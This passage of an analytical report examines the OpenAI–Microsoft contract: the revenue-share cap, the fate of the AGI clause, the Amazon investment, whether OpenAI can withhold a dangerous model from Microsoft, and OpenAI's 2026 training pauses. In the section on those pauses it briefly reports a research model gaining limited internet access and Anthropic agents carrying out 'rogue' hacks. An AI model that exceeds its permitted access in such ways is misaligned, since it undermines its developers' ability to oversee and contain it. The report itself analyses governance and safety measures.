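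A source told CNBC that the rate stays at 20 percent (Quartz, 2026). At that rate, OpenAI would reach a $38 billion cap after $190 billion in revenue. As an illustration, assume its revenue is $40 billion in 2026, $70 billion in 2027 and $110 billion in 2028. If the cap counts payments from the start of 2026, OpenAI would reach it around September 2028 and owe nothing more. But neither company has said when the count starts, and it could include payments from earlier years.

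Business Chief also gives an estimate that the cap will save OpenAI $97 billion through 2030. That implies OpenAI would have paid $135 billion without the cap, which is 20 percent of $675 billion, so the estimate seems to assume that OpenAI will bring in about $675 billion by the end of 2030. If OpenAI brought in $250 billion instead, the cap would save it only $12 billion. The estimate also seems to assume that no panel would have verified AGI before 2031, since verification would have ended the payments.

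In return for the cap, OpenAI gave up the chance to stop paying early by reaching AGI. That chance was probably worth less than the cap. In the example above, OpenAI would have paid $22 billion by the end of 2027. If a panel had verified AGI at that point, the old terms would have cost OpenAI $16 billion less than the cap. If no panel had verified AGI by the end of 2030, they would have cost it $97 billion more than the cap. OpenAI would therefore have needed to be about 86 percent sure of verification by the end of 2027 to prefer the old terms. With lower revenue, that threshold would have been lower, but the outcome would still have depended on a panel whose members might disagree about what AGI means.

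### Whether the AGI clause is dead

Willison and The Verge took the phrase about technology progress to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied, though Willison added "as far as I can tell". Foley also wrote that the "until AGI" condition was gone. Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* (2026) called the phrase only an "apparent reference" to the clause. Since the payments had depended on verification, it's hard to see what progress the phrase could refer to other than progress toward AGI.

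They are right about the payments, but the phrase applies only to those. The companies dropped the exclusive licence and Azure's exclusive right to host OpenAI's API outright. AGI would also have ended the compute thresholds and Microsoft's access to research IP. The April announcement doesn't mention either of these or the panel.

An amendment usually leaves in force whatever it does not change, which suggests that the unmentioned terms survive. But companies sometimes replace a whole contract when they amend it, and OpenAI and Microsoft wrote that they wanted to "simplify" their partnership. Dropping a panel that had little left to decide would have been an obvious way to do that. In April the companies also did not repeat their February assurance that the definition of AGI and the process were unchanged. This is weak evidence of a change, because they gave that assurance to show that the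 Amazon deal had altered nothing, whereas in April they were announcing changes.

The best evidence that the panel is gone is Brockman's remark in September 2026 that AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger. He was in a good position to know, but he may have been thinking only of the payments and exclusivity. The whole clause probably no longer applies, but the contract may still contain a procedure for verifying AGI.

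If the companies abolished the panel but left the research IP term alone, nobody could verify AGI and Microsoft's access would run through 2030. They could instead have ended that access early or extended it to match the main licence. Suleyman's comparison of training costs in October 2026 suggests that Microsoft still had some inside knowledge, although it could have obtained that knowledge under its licence to the models or before the amendment.

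There is even less evidence about the compute thresholds. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) described a rewritten agreement that gave Microsoft the freedom to compete directly with OpenAI. But Microsoft had been free to pursue AGI since October 2025, when the companies introduced the thresholds, so that freedom does not show that the thresholds have since been removed. If they survive, they apply until OpenAI declares AGI. If the companies abolished the declaration procedure without changing this term, the thresholds would literally be permanent, which would be odd for Microsoft to accept.

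The companies also didn't mention models built after AGI or the safety guardrails for them. They wrote that Microsoft would "continue" to have its licence through 2032, which suggests the licence still covers those models. It is unknown whether the guardrails remain.

If the panel survives, OpenAI has much less reason to use it. Verification would no longer save OpenAI money or free it to license its models elsewhere. At most, verification would end Microsoft's access to research methods early, and OpenAI's declaration of AGI would free Microsoft from the compute thresholds.

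The table compares the four versions of the contract. The 2023 entries are the least certain, because accounts of that agreement conflict.

| Version | Who decides | What AGI ends | How long Microsoft's rights last | Exclusive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board | Microsoft's licence and other commercial terms, for AGI systems | Until AGI | Partly: Microsoft was "preferred partner", with an exclusive licence to GPT-3 from 2020 |
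| 2023 | OpenAI's board, probably alone; a second test based on profit needed Microsoft's approval of the method | Probably Microsoft's access to newer technology | Through 2030, or until AGI if sooner | Yes |
| October 2025 | OpenAI declares AGI and an expert panel verifies it | Exclusivity, the revenue share, access to research IP and the compute thresholds | Models and products: through 2032. Research IP: through 2030, or until verification if sooner | Until AGI |
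| April 2026 | Nobody, as far as the payments and exclusivity are concerned; the panel's fate is unknown | Nothing announced; possibly access to research IP and the compute thresholds | Models and products: through 2032. Research IP: unknown | No |

### The Amazon deal

On 27 February 2026, two months before the amendment, Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. Amazon announced that its cloud business, AWS, would be the only outside cloud distributor of Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing teams of AI agents. The companies were also building a "stateful" service that would let agents remember earlier work.

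The stateful service came close to breaching Microsoft's rights, because Azure was still the only cloud allowed to host "stateless" APIs, where each request stands alone. Suppose an agent on Amazon's service spends a week planning a business trip. The service remembers the traveller's budget, but each time the agent makes a decision, it might send the budget and everything else to an OpenAI model in a new request. Microsoft could call each of those requests stateless even if Amazon called the service as a whole stateful. In their February statement, OpenAI and Microsoft wrote that Azure would host any stateless calls from the Amazon partnership, but they did not explain how to tell which calls were stateless.

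In March the Financial Times reported that Microsoft was considering suing Amazon and OpenAI for breaching its exclusive cloud partnership, according to CRN's *Microsoft, OpenAI Alter Partnership Terms, Revenue Share*. Microsoft never sued, but if it had persuaded a court to stop Amazon's collaboration with OpenAI, OpenAI could have lost $35 billion in funding. GeekWire found in Amazon's stock-market filings that Amazon was due to invest $15 billion in OpenAI by the end of March and another $35 billion later, and that its obligation to invest the $35 billion would end if the companies' collaboration agreement did.

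The amendment removed most of the grounds for such a dispute by letting OpenAI sell all its products on any cloud. The companies did not give Amazon as their reason, but the timing makes it a likely one. The new deal seemed to Foley to be Microsoft's official approval of what was already happening, since OpenAI had agreements with both Amazon and Google.

Some of Amazon's money may depend on AGI. Two days before the companies signed, while the terms were still under negotiation, The Information reported that the $35 billion would depend on OpenAI either reaching an AGI milestone or pursuing a stock-market listing, according to Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026). Amazon's filings confirm that a listing would oblige Amazon to invest. They also include a second trigger, a "Mandatory Funding Event", whose definition Amazon redacted.

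Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was "not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached". GeekWire took this as a sign that the hidden trigger was not AGI. An AGI milestone is still possible, however, because Altman was ruling out deals that end at AGI, and this trigger would instead require Amazon to pay. The only public evidence for such a milestone is a report about unfinished negotiations.

If Amazon's deal has such a milestone, AGI would oblige Amazon to hand over $35 billion, whereas under Microsoft's old contract it would have ended Microsoft's income from OpenAI and its exclusivity. Under the October 2025 terms, OpenAI could therefore have gained from AGI in two ways, by collecting Amazon's money and by ending its payments to Microsoft. The April amendment left only the incentive to collect Amazon's money. The two contracts could also have defined AGI differently, so OpenAI might have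 reached it under one and not the other.

Amazon doesn't yet have to pay under the listing trigger, because OpenAI's draft registration statement is still confidential. Once OpenAI gives notice of such a filing, Amazon must invest within four weeks of the notice or five business days of the public version, whichever is later. Amazon may invest sooner, and its obligation expires at the end of 2028.

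### What each company gained and gave up

OpenAI gained access to customers who prefer other clouds, which its chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, emphasised when announcing the deal on LinkedIn, as quoted in W.Media's *Microsoft and OpenAI revise partnership terms*. OpenAI can also license its models to Microsoft's competitors, and a cap on its payments to Microsoft makes its finances easier to explain to investors before a listing. It gave up its share of Microsoft's OpenAI-related revenue, for which neither company has given a figure, and the chance to end its own payments by reaching AGI.

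Microsoft gave up its exclusivity and, if OpenAI grows as fast as the $97 billion estimate assumes, a lot of future income. It's less obvious why it agreed, but one reason is that it owns part of OpenAI. If it still holds about a quarter, a $97 billion saving for OpenAI is worth roughly $24 billion to Microsoft. Microsoft may also have expected OpenAI to grow more slowly, in which case the cap would cost it much less.

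Microsoft also needs OpenAI to be able to pay its cloud bills. Foley reported that early in 2026 Microsoft had a $625 billion backlog of cloud orders, 45 percent of it from OpenAI. OpenAI's orders came to about $281 billion, far more than the revenue share would bring in even without a cap. Restricting where OpenAI could sell its products made it harder for the company to earn the money it had promised to spend with Microsoft.

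Microsoft still receives a share of the revenue when OpenAI sells through a competing cloud provider. In February, OpenAI and Microsoft wrote that the revenue share had always included these sales. At 20 percent, $10 billion of sales through Amazon would bring Microsoft $2 billion. But if OpenAI is going to reach the cap on revenue-share payments anyway, Microsoft gets the same total sooner.

Analysts at Foley's firm, Directions on Microsoft, saw other advantages. Wes Miller thought the amendment should help distract regulators who worried that Microsoft was locking customers in. David Berry argued that Microsoft could now offer the best models from any company, while OpenAI would have to be the best to attract cloud providers. This describes the market fairly, but Microsoft was already working with Anthropic, so it didn't need the amendment to offer other companies' models.

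The loss of exclusivity has not visibly reduced Microsoft's income from OpenAI. In the year to June 2026, Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion of revenue from its commercial arrangements with OpenAI (Prior, *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*, 2026). That was about 7 percent of its total revenue. In October it reported another $10 billion from a single quarter, nearly 11 percent of that quarter's revenue (24matins, *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois*, 2026). These totals combine the revenue share with other business such as cloud services, so outsiders can't use them to work out how close OpenAI is to the cap.

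## Whether OpenAI can withhold a finished model

OpenAI appears free to withhold a finished model from the public, because no published term obliges it to release anything. It is much less clear that OpenAI can deny Microsoft access to a finished model, because Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's models through 2032.

Even if nobody sells a model, it matters whether Microsoft has a copy, partly because the copy could be stolen. If each company had a 2 percent chance a year of having the model's weights stolen, keeping a copy at both would nearly double the risk, to about 4 percent. Microsoft might also disagree that the model was dangerous, and could then act on that opinion unless the contract prohibited it.

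### Keeping a model from the public

In their October 2025 announcement, Microsoft and OpenAI listed no duty to release a model and no minimum number of releases. They added neither in April 2026. The closest term is Azure's head start on new products, which applies only once OpenAI decides to launch one. The revenue share doesn't force a release either, because OpenAI owes Microsoft a percentage of its revenue, and a model it doesn't sell earns none.

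The full contract could still contain such a duty, because some licences require the owner to deliver new versions on a schedule. But Altman testified that Microsoft may commercialise only what OpenAI itself commercialises. That limit would be nearly pointless if Microsoft could force OpenAI to commercialise a model.

OpenAI's founding documents might also create a duty to release its technology. Its articles of incorporation, on the exhibit list that TechYes copied, commit it to "seek to distribute" the technology for the public benefit "when applicable". The phrases "seek to" and "when applicable" give a board wide discretion to hold back a dangerous model. Musk argued that he had donated on the condition that OpenAI would be open source, according to the judge's January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (FindLaw). But in an email exchange that began in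 January 2016, Sutskever wrote that it would make sense to be less open as OpenAI got closer to building AI, and Musk replied "Yup".

OpenAI has withheld a finished model before. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, an early language model, but released only a small version because it worried that people would use the full one to produce misleading text in bulk. It published larger versions in stages and the full model that November. Microsoft first invested in OpenAI that July, and OpenAI continued the staged release. However, GPT-2 had little commercial value, so the episode is a poor guide to how Microsoft would react if OpenAI held back a model worth billions.

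Microsoft has pressed OpenAI to earn money sooner. In 2022 the goal people inside OpenAI cited most was $100 million in revenue, according to notes Murati made at the time. Altman had told employees that Nadella and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, needed to see it before the next investment, GeekWire reported. In January 2023 Altman asked Nadella when he would like OpenAI to start charging for ChatGPT, and Nadella replied that "sooner is best". These episodes suggest that Microsoft would object strongly to losing a valuable release, even if it had no right to insist on one, though neither episode involved a model that OpenAI considered unsafe.

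### Could Microsoft release it instead?

Microsoft can run its own copies of OpenAI's models, so a decision by OpenAI not to sell one protects the public only if Microsoft can't sell it either. Altman's testimony suggests that Microsoft can't, though no published document confirms this limit. The limit is plausible because without it, OpenAI would have had little control over when its unreleased models reached the market.

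The limit would work best if OpenAI sold the model to nobody. Suppose a model is extremely good at breaking into computer networks, and OpenAI sells it only to US national security agencies, which it may do on any company's cloud. OpenAI has now commercialised the model, so Microsoft could argue that it may do the same, and Altman's brief summary did not restrict Microsoft to the same customers. OpenAI would reply that supplying a few vetted agencies is very different from putting a model into Office. It might win that argument, but it could avoid it by selling to nobody. This gives OpenAI a reason not to offer limited access, even though that is often a sensible way to handle a model that is both dangerous and useful.

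Microsoft could also benefit from the model without selling it. Microsoft already distils OpenAI's models into its own, and a distilled model can inherit some of the original's abilities. If Microsoft distilled the hacking model and sold the result, it could say it was commercialising its own model, not OpenAI's. A ban on selling the original would then achieve very little.

In one case, the public used an OpenAI model through Microsoft before OpenAI released it. Microsoft launched a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, on 7 February 2023. When OpenAI released GPT-4 five weeks later, Microsoft disclosed that the chatbot had been running on GPT-4 since launch. Altman had appeared at Microsoft's launch event, so OpenAI evidently agreed to this. But if Altman's limit already applied then, "what OpenAI commercialises" must have included a model that only Microsoft was offering.

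The companies had a joint Deployment Safety Board to approve powerful models before release, but it failed to do this at least once. Roose (2024), in *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance*, reported former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo's account that in 2022 Microsoft had tested a new version of Bing in India that some OpenAI employees believed contained the unreleased GPT-4. Kokotajlo said people had told him that Microsoft did not get the board's approval first. A Microsoft spokesman denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model, but later confirmed that Bing had run small tests with an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand.

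OpenAI's directors learned of the test by accident when an employee mentioned it to one of them in a hallway after a long board meeting, according to Hagey's biography of Altman, *The Optimist* (2025). Hagey also writes that Altman told the directors that the joint board had approved three additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found that the joint board had approved only one.

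The India test is the best evidence that Microsoft could release a model OpenAI was holding back. The test was small, and OpenAI was planning to release GPT-4 anyway, so it was less serious than releasing a model OpenAI had rejected as unsafe. But it shows the weakness of relying on a contract, because once Microsoft has the weights, OpenAI may learn that Microsoft has broken a rule only after people are already using the model. The companies did not mention the joint board in their October 2025 or April 2026 announcements.

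### One dangerous model under three versions of the contract

Suppose OpenAI builds a model for drug companies and finds that the model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. OpenAI can't remove this ability without ruining the model, so it decides not to sell the model. The model is bad at most other work, so nobody thinks it is AGI. Can OpenAI withhold it from Microsoft?

Under the 2019 contract, OpenAI might have been able to withhold the virus model. Microsoft's exclusive commercial licence covered one of OpenAI's models for one year, according to the judge's order on FindLaw. It is unclear who chose which model to license, but if OpenAI did, it could have chosen a different one. The AGI clause would not have helped, because the virus model isn't AGI.

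OpenAI's position weakened as Microsoft's rights grew. Microsoft obtained broader rights to commercialise OpenAI's IP in March 2021 and expanded its IP rights again in January 2023. By October 2025 it had rights to OpenAI's models and products in general, which would normally include a model built for drug companies.

OpenAI could argue that the model became internal when OpenAI dropped its plan to sell it, but the companies' wording on internal models is unclear. It could not easily demand safety guardrails, because the companies announced those only for models built after AGI. A stronger argument might be that permission to use a model does not include a right to receive it. In February 2026, however, the companies wrote that Microsoft kept its "exclusive license and access to intellectual property", according to the text OpenAI published. A right of access would mean little if OpenAI could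 refuse it at will. So Microsoft probably had a right to the virus model under the October 2025 terms, though if Altman is correct, it had no right to sell it.

The April 2026 amendment changed little for this model. Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive, so OpenAI could now license the model to a vaccine company. But Microsoft's rights continue, and OpenAI would find it harder to call the model internal once another company was using it.

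OpenAI could also refuse to hand over the model and wait for Microsoft to sue. US courts usually award money for a broken contract, and order a company to carry out its promise only when money would not be enough. Microsoft could argue that money would not be enough because a frontier model has no substitute. But a judge can consider the public interest before ordering delivery, and would surely hesitate to do so for a model that helps people make viruses. Microsoft would more likely receive damages. If it had no right to sell the model, its losses might be fairly small.

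Microsoft might not want this model, since Microsoft would share the blame if someone misused it. A serious dispute is more likely over a model whose danger is debatable. For example, a new model might be a little better than its rivals at helping hackers and far better at writing software. OpenAI's safety staff might want to withhold it, while Microsoft might think the benefits clearly outweighed the risks. A judge would then have less reason to refuse Microsoft's request, and the damages could be very large.

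### Microsoft's other powers

Microsoft has also held powers over OpenAI that do not depend on its licence to the models. Two of them reportedly appear in a January 2026 filing in *Musk v. Altman*: a right to end the contract if OpenAI replaced its chief executive, and a veto over open-sourcing. These two are less certain than the others because the judge did not mention them when she summarised the contracts that month.

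| Power | Dates from | Best evidence | Still in force in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending the contract if OpenAI replaced its chief executive | 2019 | Reported court filing | Unknown |
| Veto over open-sourcing | 2021 | Reported court filing | At least partly gone |
| Approval of changes to OpenAI's structure | 2019 | OpenAI memo and Wetter's testimony | Unknown since the 2025 restructuring |
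| Part in "major decisions" on commercialisation | 2023 or earlier | Nadella's testimony | Unknown |
| Microsoft staff inside OpenAI | 2023 or earlier | Nadella's testimony | Probably |

Microsoft's right to end the contract over a change of chief executive would matter most if OpenAI's board wanted to withhold a model and the chief executive refused. The board might have to replace the chief executive to get its way, and OpenAI could then lose a contract it relied on for its computers. Knowing this, the board might compromise on the model.

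Microsoft's veto over open-sourcing would have let it stop a release but not force one. Even in 2019, OpenAI could not, during the exclusive year, open-source the model it had licensed to Microsoft. Microsoft presumably wanted to protect what it had paid for, but a veto would also have kept the weights of dangerous models off the internet. Since October 2025, OpenAI has been allowed to release the weights of models that meet certain capability criteria, so Microsoft has given up at least some of its veto.

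Wetter testified that all the limited partners in OpenAI's old for-profit arm had approval rights over major decisions, as Lopatto (2026) reported. Microsoft had 85 percent of the votes, so it could veto these decisions, while the other partners together could not block anything it supported. The companies have not said whether Microsoft kept these rights when the for-profit arm became a corporation.

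None of the decisions known to need this approval is about releasing models. Nadella's testimony described a potentially broader right to participate in "major decisions" that affected the commercialisation of OpenAI's technology, Piedmont Exedra reported. Withholding a finished model affects commercialisation, so OpenAI might have to consult Microsoft first. But a right to participate doesn't include a right to approve, so OpenAI could presumably withhold the model despite Microsoft's objections. Nadella testified that Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's intellectual property but no control over the company, according to a Wall Street Journal account relayed by Waters (2026) in *Nadella’s Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft’s Deep Stake in OpenAI Amid Musk Lawsuit*.

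Microsoft's staff inside OpenAI have no vote, but they can learn about its work. Microsoft could place one person there for every ten OpenAI employees, or 500 in a company of 5,000. This matters because Microsoft can't ask for a model it doesn't know about. OpenAI could restrict who works on a sensitive project, but it would struggle to hide a major new model from hundreds of Microsoft staff.

### The crisis of November 2023

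In November 2023 OpenAI's board voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman. Microsoft strongly disliked the decision and helped to get it reversed in five days without using any formal power. The board had relied partly on a report by Sutskever, then a director, that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment unsuited to developing safe AGI. Murati warned Nadella and Scott only 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard the news.

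Microsoft could have threatened to end the contract if it still had the right to do so over a change of chief executive, but GeekWire's account of Microsoft's messages from those days describes no such threat. By Saturday evening, Microsoft's lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and his colleagues. Microsoft estimated that hiring OpenAI's staff and matching their pay and unvested shares would cost about $25 billion. Nadella announced on Sunday night that Microsoft was ready to hire Altman and key members of his team, and hundreds of OpenAI's employees said they would leave for Microsoft.

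The next day, Nadella told the journalist Kara Swisher on her podcast, "We have all the IP rights and all the capability." He described Microsoft as "below them, above them, around them" and said customers would have nothing to worry about if OpenAI disappeared tomorrow.

The licence made Microsoft's offer much more threatening than an ordinary job offer. At Google, the same people would have had to start again with Google's models, but at Microsoft they could have kept working with the models they had built at OpenAI. The board would have kept its legal powers, including the power to declare AGI, but would have had few people left to build anything.

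Musk's lawyers questioned Nadella about the "below them, above them" remark at the 2026 trial. Nadella testified that he had wanted to reassure investors that it would not all "crumble" and to "hang onto the band" that created the technology, as Field and Lopatto (2026) reported. He had also tried to assure Microsoft's customers that their services would continue, according to Courthouse News, and to stop Altman and Brockman from joining Google or starting a new company.

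This explanation is believable, since Microsoft's customers were using products that ran on OpenAI's models. But even if it is true, the board was under just as much pressure. Customers could feel reassured only because Microsoft had extensive rights to the technology, and those rights also gave OpenAI's employees another place to work. Sutskever testified that he voted to bring Altman back because he feared the instability would destroy OpenAI.

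Microsoft also influenced who replaced the directors. GeekWire reported that Nadella objected to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to competitors. He testified that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it. According to Lopatto (2026), Microsoft put forward 14 names, but only one of them joined the board, and not until later. Microsoft therefore seems to have had more success blocking candidates than placing its own. Its objections to Greene and Gordon were about competition, so they are weak evidence of whether it would oppose a director who wanted to withhold models.

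Dee Templeton, a Microsoft executive, then joined the board as a non-voting observer. Fortune (2025) reported that the judge at a February 2025 hearing doubted Templeton could have listened to the board's discussions without telling anyone at Microsoft about them. An observer could not have stopped the board from withholding a model, but would probably have heard about the plan early. Microsoft gave up the seat in July 2024, while regulators were examining the partnership.

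Microsoft would find it harder to repeat this over a single withheld model. In 2023 many employees were loyal to Altman, and they risked losing a planned sale of their shares. A board decision to delay a product would give them less reason to leave, particularly if colleagues who had tested the product thought it was dangerous. Hiring them would also cost far more. The planned share sale valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and by October 2025 the company was worth $500 billion. If the cost of matching employees' pay and shares rose in proportion, it would have gone from $25 billion to about $145 billion.

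### The UK regulator's finding

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority spent more than a year considering whether Microsoft had gained control of OpenAI. UK merger law distinguishes material influence over a company's policy from de facto control of it, and moving from influence to control can count as a merger. In March 2025 the regulator decided that Microsoft had a high level of material influence over OpenAI's commercial policy but did not control it. It found that Microsoft had not moved to de facto control since 2019, so it could not investigate the partnership as a merger.

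This fits the evidence from the crisis. Microsoft could not order OpenAI to release a model, but OpenAI would have had to consider carefully how Microsoft would respond if it withheld one. However, the regulator was applying a test from competition law and did not decide whether OpenAI could refuse to give Microsoft a dangerous model.

The companies have also changed their contract twice since the finding. Microsoft lost its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing and then its exclusive licence, but it now owns a large block of ordinary shares. Its influence is probably lower overall than in early 2025, because OpenAI can turn to more companies for money and computers.

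### OpenAI's own power to halt a release

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can delay a release until OpenAI has dealt with any safety concerns. OpenAI created the committee in May 2024 and gave it this authority in September, when it also made the committee independent of management, under Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University. The arrangement is close to the "second key" for dangerous releases that Altman suggested to Musk in 2015.

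In October 2025 OpenAI made commitments about the committee to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who then did not oppose its restructuring. The committee belongs to the nonprofit and can require safety measures, including halting a release, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk limits. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Kolter sits on the nonprofit's board. He is not on the company's board but may attend its meetings.

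These commitments should protect OpenAI against complaints from Microsoft as a shareholder. If the committee halted a model that would have earned $10 billion, and Microsoft complained that the directors had damaged the value of its shares, the directors could answer that they were not allowed to weigh that loss against safety. An attorney general could also take OpenAI to court for ignoring the commitments, which makes them harder to abandon than an ordinary company policy.

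A committee can halt a release only if it knows about it. OpenAI's directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 from Twitter. According to GeekWire, the director Tasha McCauley testified that it was "extremely concerning" that a major release could happen without the board knowing. Toner said she was "used to the board not being very informed". Altman said in his defence that the board had discussed a chat product for months and that ChatGPT used existing technology. The committee now has a formal role in releases, which ought to prevent a repeat, but outsiders can't easily judge how well it works. In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted a release.

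It is also unclear whether giving a model to Microsoft counts as a "release". If the word covers only offering a model to customers, OpenAI could obey the committee and still send Microsoft the weights. If it covers giving the model to any outside company, the committee could stop Microsoft from getting it. The broader meaning fits the committee's purpose better, because the committee has no authority over what Microsoft does with a copy.

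Even under that reading, the committee could not cancel Microsoft's licence. Microsoft is not a party to OpenAI's commitments to the attorneys general, and a company usually can't escape a contract by making a conflicting promise to someone else. If the committee blocked delivery of a model that Microsoft had a right to receive, OpenAI would have to persuade Microsoft to accept the decision or break the contract and risk paying damages. The contract might contain a safety exception that would prevent this conflict, but the companies have not announced one for models built before AGI.

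## Whether OpenAI can slow or pause development

OpenAI could avoid a dispute over a dangerous model by delaying it or not building it. No published term of the Microsoft contract forbids this, and OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced training twice in 2026. If OpenAI pauses, the contract mainly affects how much the pause costs and what Microsoft can do in the meantime.

### Terms that could set a pace

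A contract can set the pace of research by giving dates for new models, requiring a minimum amount of research or charging for delay. Microsoft and OpenAI announced no such terms in October 2025 or April 2026. The closest wording is in the October statement, where Microsoft called OpenAI its "frontier model partner". A laboratory that stopped development for five years would hardly fit that description, but the phrase sets no deadline.

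California Insider reported that the ceiling on Microsoft's return rose 20 percent a year, on top of an adjustment for inflation. This was the closest thing to a known penalty for delay. If OpenAI had put off its profits by two years, a $60 billion ceiling would have grown to about $86 billion even without inflation, so the nonprofit had some financial reason to hurry. This pressure ended in October 2025, when the companies removed the caps on Microsoft's returns.

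The full contract could still contain a looser duty, such as a promise to make reasonable efforts to develop new models. Joint development contracts often include one. A court would probably consider it reasonable to pause for a few weeks to fix a security problem, but OpenAI would find a three-year halt harder to defend.

### The pauses of 2026

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two main reasons. One was an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The other was early evidence that Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules.

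The two-week pause covered the latest models OpenAI intended to release. OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. It wrote that the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Some of the cost will continue, since the new monitoring uses, by OpenAI's estimate, about 20 percent as much computing as the activity it monitors. Even so, OpenAI released Astra in September.

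OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time stopping both training and evaluation of its most capable models. OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* that a research model had gained limited internet access. SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), an automated summary of a report by The Verge, adds that OpenAI also stopped running these models with tools. During the pause, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. If OpenAI applies this rule to itself, it will sometimes have to stop a run just because the safety argument is not ready.

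There is no public sign that Microsoft objected to either pause or agreed to it beforehand, and OpenAI did not mention Microsoft in its August announcement. This is weak evidence that OpenAI didn't need permission, since a company might not publish a private conversation with a partner. Microsoft had staff inside OpenAI and probably knew about the pauses anyway.

Nadella spoke favourably in public about slowing down. On 14 September, between the two pauses, Bishop's *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (2026) reported that he welcomed "deliberate pacing". He also supported "embedded evaluators", which Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had suggested too, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella Backs AI Evaluators Amid ‘Slowdown’ Debate* (2026). But he was commenting on the whole industry, which is easier than accepting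 a long delay to a model that Microsoft is waiting for.

Microsoft also had little financial reason to complain. It received $10 billion in revenue from OpenAI from July to September, well above the previous year's quarterly average. That quarter included nearly all of the second pause and probably the first. Customers kept using OpenAI's existing models while the training was stopped.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reported that Anthropic had also stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that it disclosed in late July. That probably reduced the competitive disadvantage of OpenAI's pauses, because one of its closest rivals had lost time too. The two companies had seemed to be diverging over pauses in August, when Anthropic said that a pause would not be necessary if its safeguards were followed. Axios' *OpenAI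 blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that the difference could put them on different release schedules as both prepared to go public.

These episodes show that OpenAI can stop training for a week or two without a visible dispute with Microsoft. They are much weaker evidence about a year-long pause, which could leave Microsoft selling outdated models.

### What a pause does to the revenue share

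OpenAI owes Microsoft 20 percent of its revenue, so a pause that reduces revenue also reduces what it owes. This makes a pause easier to afford than it would be under a fixed debt. If a pause costs OpenAI $5 billion of revenue, it owes Microsoft $1 billion less, so it loses $4 billion. But if OpenAI is going to reach the cap on total payments anyway, it pays that $1 billion later.

Suppose OpenAI would have earned $40 billion this year and the pause reduces that to $35 billion:

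| Arrangement | Payment this year without the pause | Payment this year with the pause | OpenAI's eventual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed debt of $8 billion a year | $8 billion | $8 billion | $5 billion |
| 20 percent share, cap never reached | $8 billion | $7 billion | $4 billion |
| 20 percent share, cap reached anyway | $8 billion | $7 billion, with $1 billion more later | $5 billion |

In the earlier illustration, OpenAI would reach the reported $38 billion cap in late September 2028. If a pause cut its 2027 revenue by $5 billion, OpenAI would reach the cap about two and a half weeks later and still pay $38 billion in total. Its only gain would be paying $1 billion of that about a year later.

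If OpenAI grows quickly, the cap makes the revenue share more like a fixed debt, though one that is easier to repay because the payments shrink in a bad year. If OpenAI grows slowly and never reaches the cap, Microsoft bears a fifth of any lost revenue. Either way, Microsoft has a reason to dislike a long pause, but the formula does not penalise OpenAI for one.

A pause in training would also not automatically cause the $5 billion loss. Sales would continue, and they might even rise at first if OpenAI can use the idle chips to serve customers. OpenAI was short of computing capacity in September 2026, when it temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan because of demand for Astra (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). The larger loss would come months later, if customers left for a rival that had kept training.

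OpenAI's commitment to buy another $250 billion of Azure services is a separate pressure. It is more like a debt, because OpenAI needs revenue to pay for the services. But the commitment doesn't require OpenAI to train new models, and OpenAI could presumably use the computing to serve customers or run safety tests.

### Did the AGI clause reward speed?

Under the original clause, reaching AGI would have freed OpenAI from sharing its most valuable technology with Microsoft. In a 2023 hypothetical that Willison quotes, the financial columnist Matt Levine imagined OpenAI paying its investors their capped return and saying "bye". The argument that the clause therefore encouraged OpenAI to build AGI as quickly as possible is weaker than it seems, because it depends on several assumptions.

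The AGI clause would have given OpenAI a reason to hurry only if OpenAI wanted its freedom from Microsoft and gained more by reaching AGI sooner. OpenAI clearly wanted its freedom by 2025, when its executives reportedly discussed declaring AGI during the negotiations. But the 2019 clause had no known expiry date, so it did not create much urgency by itself. OpenAI could have kept an AGI system from Microsoft whether it built the system in 2027 or 2035.

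The later versions of the contract gave OpenAI some financial reason not to pause. If OpenAI had revenue of $30 billion a year, a safety pause that delayed the verification of AGI by six months would have cost it $3 billion in extra payments to Microsoft under the October 2025 terms, in addition to any lost sales.

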